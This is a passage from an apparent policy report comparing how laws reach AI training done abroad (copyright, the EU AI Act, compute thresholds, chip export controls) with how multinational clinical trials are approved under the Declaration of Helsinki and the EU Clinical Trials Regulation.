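A week after the High Court's judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies, because they had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. On that view, a model can carry infringing copies across a border, so training abroad gives its developer less protection. The two courts considered different models and different evidence, so both could be right on the facts.

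Import rules of this kind are harder to apply to safety. A court can check whether a finished model reproduces a lyric, but nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer kept the model off the internet during training. A country could still ban the sale of models trained in unsafe ways, much as California bans pork from closely confined pigs. Enforcing the ban would require training records from the developer or inspections abroad.

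### Recital 106 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106 in the preamble adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) quotes the stated aim, "a level playing field" among developers. Without such a rule, a company that trained under laxer copyright law could gain an advantage in the European market.

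Scholars disagree about how much this changes. Poesen cites several, including Peukert and Rosati, who think a model sold in the EU must have been trained in line with EU copyright law. They argue that the duty to have a policy would otherwise be meaningless, since a company could promise to follow rules that never applied to its training.

Poesen himself disagrees, as does Quintais in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). In their view, the article requires a policy but does not change the territorial limits of copyright law. The recital cannot change those limits either, because recitals are not binding, as *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out. Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

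The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better. The policy would still serve some purpose under that reading, because a developer may make some of its copies in Europe. The best argument for the broader reading is that the article specifically mentions the opt-outs, which matter most when a developer is collecting training data, and developers often do that outside Europe.

On either reading, the hypothetical company needs a copyright policy before it releases its model in the EU, and the Commission can fine it for not having one. The dispute matters more to a European publisher whose articles the company copied in the UAE, because on the narrow reading the publisher has no claim under EU copyright law for that copying.

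The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, began when a Hungarian website publisher accused Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He added that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Publishers can opt out, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

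*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses whether EU law covers training abroad among the questions it treats as hypothetical, and it gives only a provisional view on some of those. If the judges follow the opinion, they will decide the case without settling whether EU law covers training abroad.

Szpunar is stricter about the chatbot's answers. An answer may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got around a paywall to retrieve the article, or if it copies the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Training the model abroad would then be no defence, because the infringement would lie in the chatbot's answers to users in Europe.

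### Other ways to choose the law

If the place of training is too easy to change, lawmakers could use another connecting factor. Poesen discusses several, and the table applies them to the invented project.

| Connecting factor | Whose copyright law would apply | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | The UAE's | The developer moves the training |
| Location of the server from which the developer copied the work | That of each country where a copied website is hosted | The copyright owner moves the work to a server in a strict country |
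| Developer's home | The United States' | The developer moves its head office |
| Effects on the market | That of each country where the model competes with protected works | The developer stays out of the strictest markets |

Poesen finds effects on the market more promising than the first three. He also suggests that courts could weigh several factors together. This would make the rule harder to evade, but a developer would not know which law applied to its training until a court had weighed the factors.

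### Moving the data centre

A company that moves its training to another country avoids the first country's territorial laws, such as those on copyright, employment and the environment. But the invented company would still have the same Californian duties, and the same duties that begin at release in the EU and South Korea. Training in the UAE instead of Britain wouldn't avoid any AI safety duty either, because neither country has one.

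That could change if host countries began to regulate training. If the UK required a licence for large training runs on its territory, for example, the invented company could keep its research team in London and train in the UAE without one. To prevent this, Parliament would have to extend the requirement to anyone who directs a training run from the UK.

### Training in several countries at once

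A developer can also spread one training run across several countries. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step and need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the other sites' changes, so slower connections are enough. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on machines in North America, Europe and Asia.

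Covenant-72B, published in early 2026, was larger. Its developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using computers that participants connected over the ordinary internet. They described it as the largest run of its kind at the time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 5×10^23 operations. The invented model used about 600 times as many.

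If the invented company split its training equally among four countries, each would host 7.5×10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. The split would not help the company, because SB 53 and the AI Act both count all the computation used to train a model, wherever it took place. Splitting the training could help the company avoid a law that counted only the computation done in one data centre or one country.

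Splitting the run can even subject the company to more laws. If the company stored the training data in all four countries, it would have to comply with four copyright laws. But a copyright owner would have to prove which works the company copied in each country, and Getty could not prove this even for a single country.

### Data embassies

Some governments let foreign data stay under foreign law. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records at a site in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy, under an agreement signed in 2017. The data embassy is still Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

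Gulf states have extended the idea to companies. A 2018 Bahraini law applies a foreign customer's home law to data the customer stores in Bahrain's data centres. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 with three kinds of "hub". In one, a cloud company could host its customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

Such agreements mainly settle who can demand access to data, and they bind only the governments that accept them. If the UAE placed the invented company's data centre under the law of a country with no AI rules, the company would still have to follow California's law, and EU law once it sold its model in the EU. But if the UAE later adopted safety rules for training, its inspectors might be unable to enter the site.

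Data embassies could also help to enforce stricter rules. For example, the UAE could agree to apply British safety law in a data centre on its territory and let British inspectors in. It could consent to their visits in advance by treaty.

### Dividing the work between companies

A developer may also try to stay below a legal threshold by sharing the work with another company. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the invented company trains its model with 3×10^26 operations and a second company then trains it further with 0.9×10^26. The threshold is 1×10^26, so the second company would normally not become a provider.

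The computation the company added is still nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If the company had used that computation to train a new model and sold it in the EU, it would have had to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. It probably avoids them by modifying an existing model instead. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a modification below one-third was significant.

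Three more companies could modify the model in turn. If each one measures the computation it adds against the total for the model it received, and adds just under a third, the total could grow from 3×10^26 to about 4×10^26, then 5.3×10^26, then 7.1×10^26. It would more than double without any of the three becoming a provider.

The guidelines limit some of these arrangements. Further training that another company does on the original provider's behalf counts as part of the same model, so the invented company could not avoid the rules just by hiring a contractor for the last stage. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it distributes a model, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second company becomes the model's provider.

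In California, the operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that uses 0.9×10^26 for initial training and 0.2×10^26 for fine-tuning has crossed it.

The law is less clear when a second company does the fine-tuning. The modified model counts as a frontier model if the original training and the fine-tuning together use more than 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computation the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the first company's computation probably does not count toward the second company's total. The table applies this reading.

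| Original model | Added by a second company | Does it become a provider in the EU? | Is it a frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 | 0.9×10^26 | No, the limit is 1×10^26 | Probably not |
| 9×10^26 | 2×10^26 | No, the limit is 3×10^26 | Yes |
| 0.9×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 | Yes, the limit is 0.3×10^26 | Probably not |

The EU's test becomes more lenient as the original model grows, while California's threshold stays the same. California's approach also has a weakness, since two companies could split the training and each stay below 10^26. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't expressly add up their computation, so a court would have to decide whether two affiliates that split the training were a single developer.

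### Rules that follow the chips

The United States can impose conditions on a foreign data centre through export controls on its chips. A controlled chip remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country, and the rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The exporter needs a licence, and the Commerce Department can set conditions on who may use the chips, how the operator protects them and what it must report. Reselling the chips or moving them to another country may require further permission.

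In November 2025 the department authorised G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A programme the department launched in 2024 had offered approved data centres easier access to chips if they accepted on-site reviews.

The US can also make the UAE's consent to inspections a condition of the licence. If the operator breaks its promises, the US can refuse the next shipment. An operator that depends on new chips every year or two has a strong reason to comply.

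The department could add safety conditions to its licences, such as a duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations or to let outside experts test the resulting models. The operator would have to pass these duties on to its customers by contract, because the developer that rents the chips may not be a party to the licence.

The US might hesitate to attach safety conditions to chip exports because too many conditions could push buyers towards Chinese chips. Other countries may also object to American officials setting the terms for AI training in their territory. And if a later administration dropped the conditions, the host country would have no safety rules of its own.

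### Why developers train abroad

Some companies have moved training because of a rule. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there. Developers can evidently move training quickly when they have enough to gain. But these companies wanted better chips, and neither newspaper suggested that they were trying to escape safety rules.

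American developers have reasons to build in the Gulf that are unrelated to safety rules. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE can offer abundant energy, state-backed investment and quick construction, which a developer would want even if every country had the same safety law. Light regulation may add to the appeal, but the choice of Abu Dhabi does not show that it did.

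Stronger evidence that a developer moved training to avoid a rule would be internal documents showing that motive, or a sudden move after a country adopted a safety law, with no comparable change in the cost of power or chips. Such a case is unlikely while so few countries impose safety duties on training itself. The fact that developers are not rushing abroad today is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a major host country began to require safety approval before training.

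## What happens when a clinical trial must meet every country's rules?

Drug trials need the kind of approval that the UK, the UAE and Kenya do not require for AI training. Before a sponsor gives an experimental drug to anyone in a country, that country's drug regulator must normally authorise the trial and a local ethics committee must approve it. A trial with sites in ten countries needs ten sets of approvals, although EU members now share a single application procedure.

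Funders and research institutions often add a second review in their own country. If a US agency pays for a trial in Uganda, an American committee reviews it under the Common Rule and a Ugandan committee reviews it under Ugandan law, unless one accepts the other's decision. The American committee knows the funder's rules, but the Ugandan committee is more likely to know whether a $50 payment to participants is a token or a month's income. A company can also choose to run its foreign sites under an investigational new drug application, the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug. The FDA's rules on consent and ethics committees then also apply there.

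A host country's refusal usually affects only its own sites. If Uganda rejects the trial, the sponsor can still run it in Kenya. But a funder can stop the whole trial by withholding the money, and a regulator in a large market can make the results almost worthless by refusing to consider them.

### Shared standards

Sponsors can run one trial in many countries because most regulators use the same guideline on good clinical practice, a standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, adopted the latest version, E6(R3), in January 2025. It is meant to help regulators accept each other's trial data, according to GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025). The main text took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the European Medicines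 Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* gives January 2027 as the date for a second annex. In a September 2025 notice, the FDA published the guideline as guidance, which does not bind companies as a regulation does.

The ethical counterpart is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, first adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. Paragraph 10 of the *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* requires researchers to consider the rules of both the country where the research originated and the country where it takes place. It also says that no national or international requirement "should reduce or eliminate any of the protections" in the Declaration. Under the Declaration, a country's rules may therefore be stricter but not looser. A side-by-side comparison by DGHO, the German society for blood and cancer medicine, shows that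 the 2013 version already had this clause, though that version addressed only physicians.

The association cannot enforce this against a government. The Declaration has legal force only where a law, funder or institution adopts it. Its wording also leaves room for disagreement. For instance, an FDA official has pointed out that it uses the word "vulnerable" without defining it.

Official standards for clinical trials rarely contradict each other outright. In *Conflicts among Multinational Ethical and Scientific Standards for Clinical Trials* (2012), Kolman, Wray and colleagues searched for documents from the 31 countries with the most active trials and from international bodies. They extracted 5,905 distinct standards from 144 documents and found only 15 substantive topics of conflict, mostly about trial design.

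Many of these were potential conflicts, which arise only in some circumstances. For example, one standard requires researchers to respect local customs, and another requires them to follow the ethical rules of the sponsor's country. A sponsor can follow both unless, say, a community leader insists on consenting for the women in the community and forbids researchers to ask the women themselves.

Even some direct conflicts are easy to resolve. Britain's Royal College of Physicians considers it unethical to pay participants a bonus for completing a trial, while the FDA allows a small one. A sponsor can satisfy both by paying no bonus. The strictest-standard rule also works for trial records, which must be kept for two to 20 years, depending on the country.

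A trial can't always meet every country's rules when those rules disagree about placebos. The FDA encourages placebo groups in some trials because a trial that compares only two active drugs can be hard to interpret. If patients do equally well on both, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Australia's health research council and Italy's national bioethics committee objected to giving patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. If one country requires a placebo group and another forbids it, no single trial design can satisfy both.

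Kolman and colleagues' result, which they found encouraging, probably understates disagreement. They used only documents available in English, collected none after November 2008 and left out genetics research. They also suggest that official bodies may avoid a controversial topic until experts agree on it. Ethics committees can also interpret the same sentence differently, as they did in the 1990s.

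### The AZT trials

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT could often prevent a pregnant woman with HIV from infecting her baby. Women took AZT during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. About 8.3% of the babies became infected, compared with 25.5% in the placebo group.

AZT cost roughly $800 for each mother and child, more than most African and many Asian health services could afford. Many women there also first saw a doctor late in pregnancy, and many breastfed, which can transmit HIV. Researchers therefore began testing shorter courses of the drug, usually against a placebo.

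One such trial, run in Bangkok by Thai researchers and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), enrolled 397 women. Half took AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery and half took a placebo. The researchers gave all the women infant formula and asked them not to breastfeed. The short course cut the transmission rate from 18.9% to 9.4%. After the result in February 1998, the CDC stopped giving women placebos in these trials.

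By then the trials had caused an international dispute. In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the placebo groups were unethical. They counted 15 trials in developing countries, nine of them funded by the US government, that gave some women no drug against HIV. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki entitled every patient in a trial, including those in the control group, to the "best proven" treatment, which women in American trials received. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one, so that every woman would get some AZT.

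Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the CDC, defended the trials in the same journal. They argued that poor countries needed to know whether a course they could afford was better than no treatment, which was what most women there were getting. If a trial found transmission rates of 15% with the short course and 8% with the long one, a health minister would learn that the short course was worse but not whether it was worth buying, because the rate without treatment varied widely from place to place. Varmus and Satcher also stressed that ethics committees and officials in the host countries had approved the trials, and some African researchers resented the suggestion that Americans should overrule them.

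The two sides disagreed about whether "best proven" meant the best treatment anywhere or the best one available locally. They also disagreed about whether a trial without a placebo could have answered the question. Some evidence on this comes from Thailand, where a Harvard-led team gave 1,437 women one of four AZT regimens and no placebo. The team dropped the shortest regimen early because 10.5% of the babies were infected, compared with 4.1% for the longest. Giving the mother a long course and the baby only three days of AZT worked about as well as the longest regimen.

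So a useful trial without a placebo was possible, at least in Thailand. But it needed more than three times as many women as the Bangkok trial, and it could not alone show how much better the shortest regimen was than no treatment. The placebo trials also supported the claim that results depend on the setting. In Ivory Coast, where the women breastfed, the short course reduced transmission at three months from 24.9% to 15.7%, a smaller proportional drop than in Bangkok.

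In the Bangkok trial, 37 babies in the placebo group were infected with HIV, compared with 18 in the AZT group, so about 19 fewer babies would have been infected if every woman had received the short course. The sponsors could have afforded AZT for a few hundred women even if Thailand could not have afforded it for everyone. The trial's defenders were right that a placebo gave a faster and clearer answer, but that does not by itself justify withholding a drug known to prevent a fatal infection.

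Committees in both the United States and the host countries reviewed and approved the trials. An extra approval adds little protection if each reviewer accepts the same reading of an ambiguous rule.

When a proven treatment exists, the current Declaration allows a placebo only if there are compelling scientific reasons and patients run no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A baby's HIV infection is such a harm, so the AZT trials would fail this test if "best proven" meant the best treatment anywhere. The survey *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* asked institutions how they prevent abuse of the exception. The most common answer, from 12 countries and the EU, was that they rely on ethics committees. Only Botswana and the EU answered that they do not distinguish between local and global standards.

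### Conditions on foreign data

Most of the patients in trials of a new European medicine may live outside Europe. In approval applications from 2005 to 2009, only 38.8% of patients in the main trials were treated in the EU or its close partners, according to the European Medicines Agency's *International workshop Meeting Report* (2011). The trials took place at more than 44,000 sites in 89 countries. European regulators influence sponsors outside Europe mainly through their power to refuse the data.

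The EU accepts a foreign trial only if the sponsor followed principles of ethics and good clinical practice equivalent to the EU's, though it need not have followed EU law itself. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on ethical and GCP aspects of clinical trials* (2012), an ethics committee in the host country must review the trial, and if the country has none, someone must set one up first. The sponsor can ask a committee elsewhere for a second opinion, but this does not replace the local review. Regulators should disregard data from a trial that had no ethics review or did not obtain consent.

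The agency also takes a side in the AZT dispute by advising regulators to reject a placebo design that would be unethical in Europe, even if patients in the host country could not otherwise get the proven treatment. Participants at the agency's workshop agreed to oppose a double standard, but they also warned against keeping research out of poorer countries, since well-run trials benefit local patients and health systems.

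The United States used to require foreign drug trials conducted outside its own application system to follow the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki or the host country's law, whichever gave participants more protection. In 2008 the FDA replaced this test in regulation 21 CFR 312.120. These trials must now be well designed and well conducted, follow good clinical practice, including ethics review and consent, and be open to an FDA inspection if the agency needs one to check the data. The FDA kept a similar test for medical devices for another decade.

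FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) gives several reasons for replacing the Declaration of Helsinki with good clinical practice. The new standard included detailed duties, such as monitoring, that the Declaration lacked and that would make the data more reliable. The World Medical Association could also revise the Declaration without the FDA's agreement, which might leave sponsors unsure which version applied. Critics replied that the regulation named the 1989 version, so later revisions could not change American law. The FDA answered that relying on an outdated version was also confusing.

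The FDA objected more substantially to the 2000 revision, which followed the AZT dispute. Paragraph 29 required researchers to test new treatments against the best current ones and allowed placebos only where no proven treatment existed. The FDA considered this incompatible with American law, which requires a company to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that its drug works. The agency also objected to paragraph 30, which promised that participants would receive the best treatment identified by the study once it ended. It regarded that as a matter of health care policy outside its mission.

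Some commenters proposed requiring both the Declaration and good clinical practice. The FDA declined, arguing that its new definition already protected participants' rights, safety and well-being. It does in general terms, but it doesn't specify what treatment a control group should get, which was the main issue in the AZT trials. The change therefore made it easier for the FDA to check data but gave up a clearer ethical limit.

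Others feared that the FDA would now accept data collected in breach of the host country's law. The agency answered that sponsors still had to obey that law and that the host could refuse or stop a trial. This leaves enforcement to the host, which may have few inspectors. If a trial fails the FDA's test, the agency won't accept it as support for an application, but it will still examine the data for signs that the drug is dangerous.

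If the FDA wanted a placebo group that European regulators would reject, a company might have to run two trials or give up one market. Industry representatives at the 2010 European workshop raised this kind of conflict between what regulators seem to require and what ethics allows.

### Ethics dumping and its loopholes

The European Commission uses the term "ethics dumping" for research that people from richer countries take abroad because it would not be allowed at home. It can be deliberate or happen because researchers don't understand local conditions.

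To receive funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, applicants must confirm that any work outside the Union would also have been allowed in at least one member state. A team can pass this test even if the other 26 prohibit the experiment, as it could under unrestricted mutual recognition. However, funders can impose further conditions, and the host country's law still applies.

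The TRUST code of 2018 is stricter in some respects. An EU-funded project wrote it with help from communities that had been research subjects. The code calls for review by a committee in the host country wherever one exists, even if a committee in a rich country has already approved the work. It also says that research a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict should not move to a poorer one. It allows exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, but researchers must justify those exceptions openly. The European Commission applies the code to the research it funds, but a private company that takes no such money can ignore it.

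In 2016 a small American company, Rational Vaccines, avoided all these reviews. Its co-founder William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, tested a live herpes vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Most were Americans who already had herpes and travelled there for the injections. No ethics committee oversaw the trial, and the company did not seek the FDA's permission. After Kaiser Health News reported on it in 2017, the government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had informed its health ministry. Some participants later complained of side effects and sued.

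In the St Kitts case, the company took patients from a country with strict rules to a place where nobody was checking. This differs from the usual picture of ethics dumping, in which a company goes abroad to find poor patients. Requiring every country's approval works only if the sponsor applies for it or someone notices that the sponsor hasn't.

The FDA could have refused the data in a later application, but the company could still use the results to raise money. Investors, including Peter Thiel, put about $7 million into it after the trial. The threat of refusal does little to deter a sponsor that first needs to impress investors, and it can't protect people who have already had the injections. Halford's university had more direct power over him. It at first denied responsibility, but after his death it acknowledged to American officials that there had been serious breaches of research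 rules.

### Delay and enforcement

A trial that needs approval from many countries is likely to be delayed even if each country is fairly quick. Suppose each of five countries independently has a one-in-five chance of taking more than six months. The chance that all five finish within six months is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sponsor can start in the faster countries while it waits for the others, so the delay mainly affects patients in the slower ones. A trial of a rare disease, which needs patients from every country, may have to wait for the slowest approval.

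Strict rules can also drive sponsors away. In 2013, after a public outcry over deaths in trials, India required sponsors to compensate participants even if an experimental drug merely failed to work. The NIH suspended dozens of trials in India, and the number of new trials approved there fell from 262 in 2012 to 107 in 2013. The Indian Supreme Court's scrutiny of approvals that year also contributed to the fall. India later narrowed the compensation rule.

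It is harder to measure what the rules prevented, since nobody counts the trials that sponsors redesigned or never proposed. There is better evidence that regulators act when they find unreliable data. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of generic medicines, many already on sale, after French inspectors found manipulated heart tracings at GVK Biosciences, a research company in India. Cases of similar size over missing consent are hard to find, perhaps because forgery is easier to prove years later than pressure on a patient to sign.

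The FDA now plans to check foreign trials earlier. In *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (September 2026), senior FDA officials promised closer scrutiny of foreign data. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) predicts more inspections abroad, including of phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. It also warns that the agency may reject data from sites it cannot inspect. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that officials are especially worried about early trials in places where political conditions or human rights abuses make free consent doubtful. Past audits have found invented participants and concealed side effects.

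The United States also has a commercial reason to be strict about foreign trials. China's share of the world's drug development programmes rose from 8.0% in 2015 to 32.3% in 2024, while the American share fell from 48.2% to 37.4%, according to *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Early trials are faster and cheaper in China. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, reports that the US health department announced reforms in June 2026 to attract these trials back. In September the FDA began a pilot programme to shorten the path to a first human trial. Closer inspection of foreign trials could protect participants in China, but faster approval will protect participants in the United States only if reviewers still have time to find problems.

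## How does approval by one lead country or committee work?

Under lead-site approval, one country or committee does work that each of the others would have to repeat. The European Union uses a partial version for drug trials. One member state leads the scientific review, but each state still checks the consent forms and hospitals in its own territory and can refuse to host the trial. In the United States, a single ethics committee decides for all the American sites of a federally funded study, but this rule doesn't cover sites in other countries.

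### One application in two parts

Until 2022, a sponsor that wanted to test a drug in several EU countries had to apply separately in each. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014), it now sends one application to all of them through an online portal.

Suppose a sponsor plans a trial of a heart drug in Belgium, Poland, Spain and Sweden. It proposes Belgium as the "reporting Member State", the country that leads the review. If Spain also wants the role and the four countries can't agree, Belgium leads because the sponsor proposed it.

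Part I of the application covers the science. Belgium's reviewers weigh the expected benefits against the risks to patients, check whether the trial's size and design will give reliable results, and look at the drug's manufacture and labelling. They send a draft report to the other three countries for comment. Belgium then finishes the report and must record how it dealt with every comment. Only Belgium may put questions about the science to the sponsor, so the sponsor doesn't have to answer four overlapping lists of questions.

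Each country reviews Part II for itself. This part covers matters that vary from place to place, such as consent, recruitment, payments to participants, data protection, compensation for injuries and the suitability of the doctors and hospitals.

Each country then makes one decision on the whole application. If Belgium has accepted the science, the others must accept that conclusion too, unless they can rely on one of three grounds in Article 8(2):

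- Participants would get worse treatment than patients normally get in that country.
- The trial would break certain national laws, such as restrictions on using particular types of human cells.
- The country has concerns about safety or the reliability of the data, and it raised them during the review.

The first ground raises the same question as the AZT trials. If most Swedish heart patients already take an effective drug and most Polish patients do not, Sweden could object to a placebo group that Poland accepts.

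Ethics committees have a separate veto. A country must refuse the trial if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion that is valid nationwide under that country's law. The committee is not limited to the three grounds. National law sets the scope of its review, which may cover the science as well as consent. A Polish committee could therefore stop the Polish part of the trial over a risk that the Polish regulator failed to raise in time.

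The lead has more power to stop a trial than to start one. If Belgium rejects the science, its conclusion binds all four countries. If Belgium accepts the science, any of the others can still refuse the trial for reasons of its own, but only for its own territory. This arrangement is stricter than following the lead alone but more lenient than requiring unanimity, because a refusal in Poland doesn't stop the trial in Sweden.

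### How the deadlines add up to 106 days

The Regulation limits the time for each step, and the limits add up to 106 days if the sponsor has to correct its application and answer questions.

| Step | Days without corrections or questions | Extra days with them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewing it | 45 | 31 |
| Deciding | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 46 |

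The 15 extra days give the sponsor ten to complete the application and the lead five to check it again. Of the 45 days for review, the lead has 26 to write its draft, all the countries have 12 to comment, and the lead has seven to finish the report. If the lead asks questions, the sponsor has up to 12 days to answer. The countries then have another 12 days for joint review, and the lead has seven more after that. The countries review Part II at the same time and within the same limits, so Part II adds nothing to the total. For gene and cell therapies and some other biotechnology drugs, the lead can take 50 more days to consult experts, which raises the maximum to 156 days.

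Missing a deadline hurts the sponsor more than the regulators. If the sponsor answers a scientific question late, its application lapses in every country, but if a country decides late, the lead country's conclusion on the science becomes the late country's decision. A slow regulator therefore can't hold up the trial, but patients could in principle join before their own country has finished checking the consent forms.

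### How well it has worked

In December 2025 the EU's health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, said trials in the EU take "well over 100 days" to approve on average, compared with roughly 60 in the UK, according to Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act aims to cut clinical trial timelines*. An average so close to the legal maximum would mean most applications prompt questions and few countries finish early.

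Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) lists the complaints as long and unpredictable timelines, ethics committees that work in parallel, and little freedom to change a trial once it is under way. Researchers at universities and hospitals have fewer staff than drug companies to deal with these problems. Patrick-Brown and colleagues, who run trials at such institutions, report in *Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation* (2024) that they had to learn an awkward new portal, and that although it gave them one place to apply, countries still wanted different documents for Part II.

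The European Economic Area's (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) share of the world's clinical trials also fell, from 18% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026). China's share rose from less than 10% to nearly 30%. Europe's share of commercially sponsored trials fell from 22% to 12%, according to the Commission's reform proposal on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange documents.

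The Clinical Trials Regulation can't explain most of this fall, because at least eight of the ten years came before it applied in January 2022. Sponsors could still start trials under the old rules for another year. Europe's share could also have fallen while its number of trials held steady, since the world total grew substantially over the decade. The figures do show that separate national applications had not kept trials in Europe. Judging the Regulation itself would require comparing approval times for similar trials before and after 2022.

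Approval is also only part of the wait. The European Medicines Agency's *EU tracks progress towards 2030 clinical trial targets* (2026) reports that 40.5% of trials recruited participants within 200 days, and the EU wants about two-thirds to do so by 2030. Approval can take up to 106 days, which leaves at least 94, so many of the trials that took longer than 200 days must have lost time elsewhere, perhaps in negotiating contracts with hospitals.

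### What the Biotech Act would change

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, which would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation. The table compares the current rules with the proposal's text, which the Council of the EU has published.

| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of lead | The countries agree on one, with the sponsor's choice as the fallback | The sponsor's choice, if that country accepts |
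| Longest review with questions | 106 days | 75 days |
| Longest review without questions | 60 days, or 75 if the application was incomplete | 47 days |
| Time for other countries to comment on the draft | 12 days | 7 days |
| Refusal over safety or data | Allowed if the country raised the concern during the review | No longer a separate ground |
| Ethics review of the science | National law decides who does it | The lead's ethics committee must do it |
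| Ethics committee's veto | Yes | Yes |

The 75 days consist of 42 for checking and reviewing the application, 28 for questions and five for the decision. The 42 days would start when the sponsor applies, whereas the present 45 start only once the lead has confirmed that the application is complete. Under the proposal, the completeness check could take 21 days if something was missing, and the lead would have to circulate its draft on whether the drug is safe enough to test by day 28. It might then have only a week to finish the draft after accepting the application as complete, compared with 26 days now. The lead could start reading earlier, but perhaps without the missing documents.

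The change would affect gene and cell therapies most. Sidley notes that the proposal would abolish the 50-day extension for reviewing them because regulators now have more experience with these therapies. The maximum review time for such a trial would fall from 156 days to 75.

The proposal would strengthen the lead country mainly by limiting what the others can object to. Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026) describes the lead's assessment as a reference for the other countries, which would reduce duplicated work. The others could comment only on grounds for opting out or on problems that would make their own ethics committees refuse approval. A country could opt out later only if it had raised the issue in the seven days allowed for comments and thought the lead had not dealt with it properly.

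Safety objections could still block a trial, because the ethics committees would keep their veto. A Swedish regulator worried about the dose could no longer refuse the heart trial on that ground, but a Swedish ethics committee could, if Swedish law lets it consider the dose. That would move a scientific dispute from a drug regulator to a committee that may know less about toxicology.

The proposal would also let a country rely on the lead's ethics committee for the parts of Part II that are the same everywhere. The country would have 28 days from the application to decide. A country that distrusts the lead's committee could still review those parts itself.

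The lead country could accept the science but refuse to authorise the trial at home, for example because its own ethics committee objected to the consent form. Once another country had authorised the trial, the lead could ask to hand over its role. This arrangement makes sense if the problem is local, but patients elsewhere might reasonably want to know why the country that accepted the science would not allow the trial at home.

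The trial reforms were still under negotiation in the second half of 2026. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) concerns a companion law on genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, not the regulation that contains the trial rules. A working party of the Council of the EU (2026) reviewed the trial rules on 9 and 10 July and gave governments until 17 July to suggest changes. Members of the European Parliament had proposed at least 857 amendments, judging by the numbering of the Parliament's *Amendments 603–857*. The shorter deadlines and the limits on objections could change before the two institutions agree on a text.

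### The FAST-EU pilot

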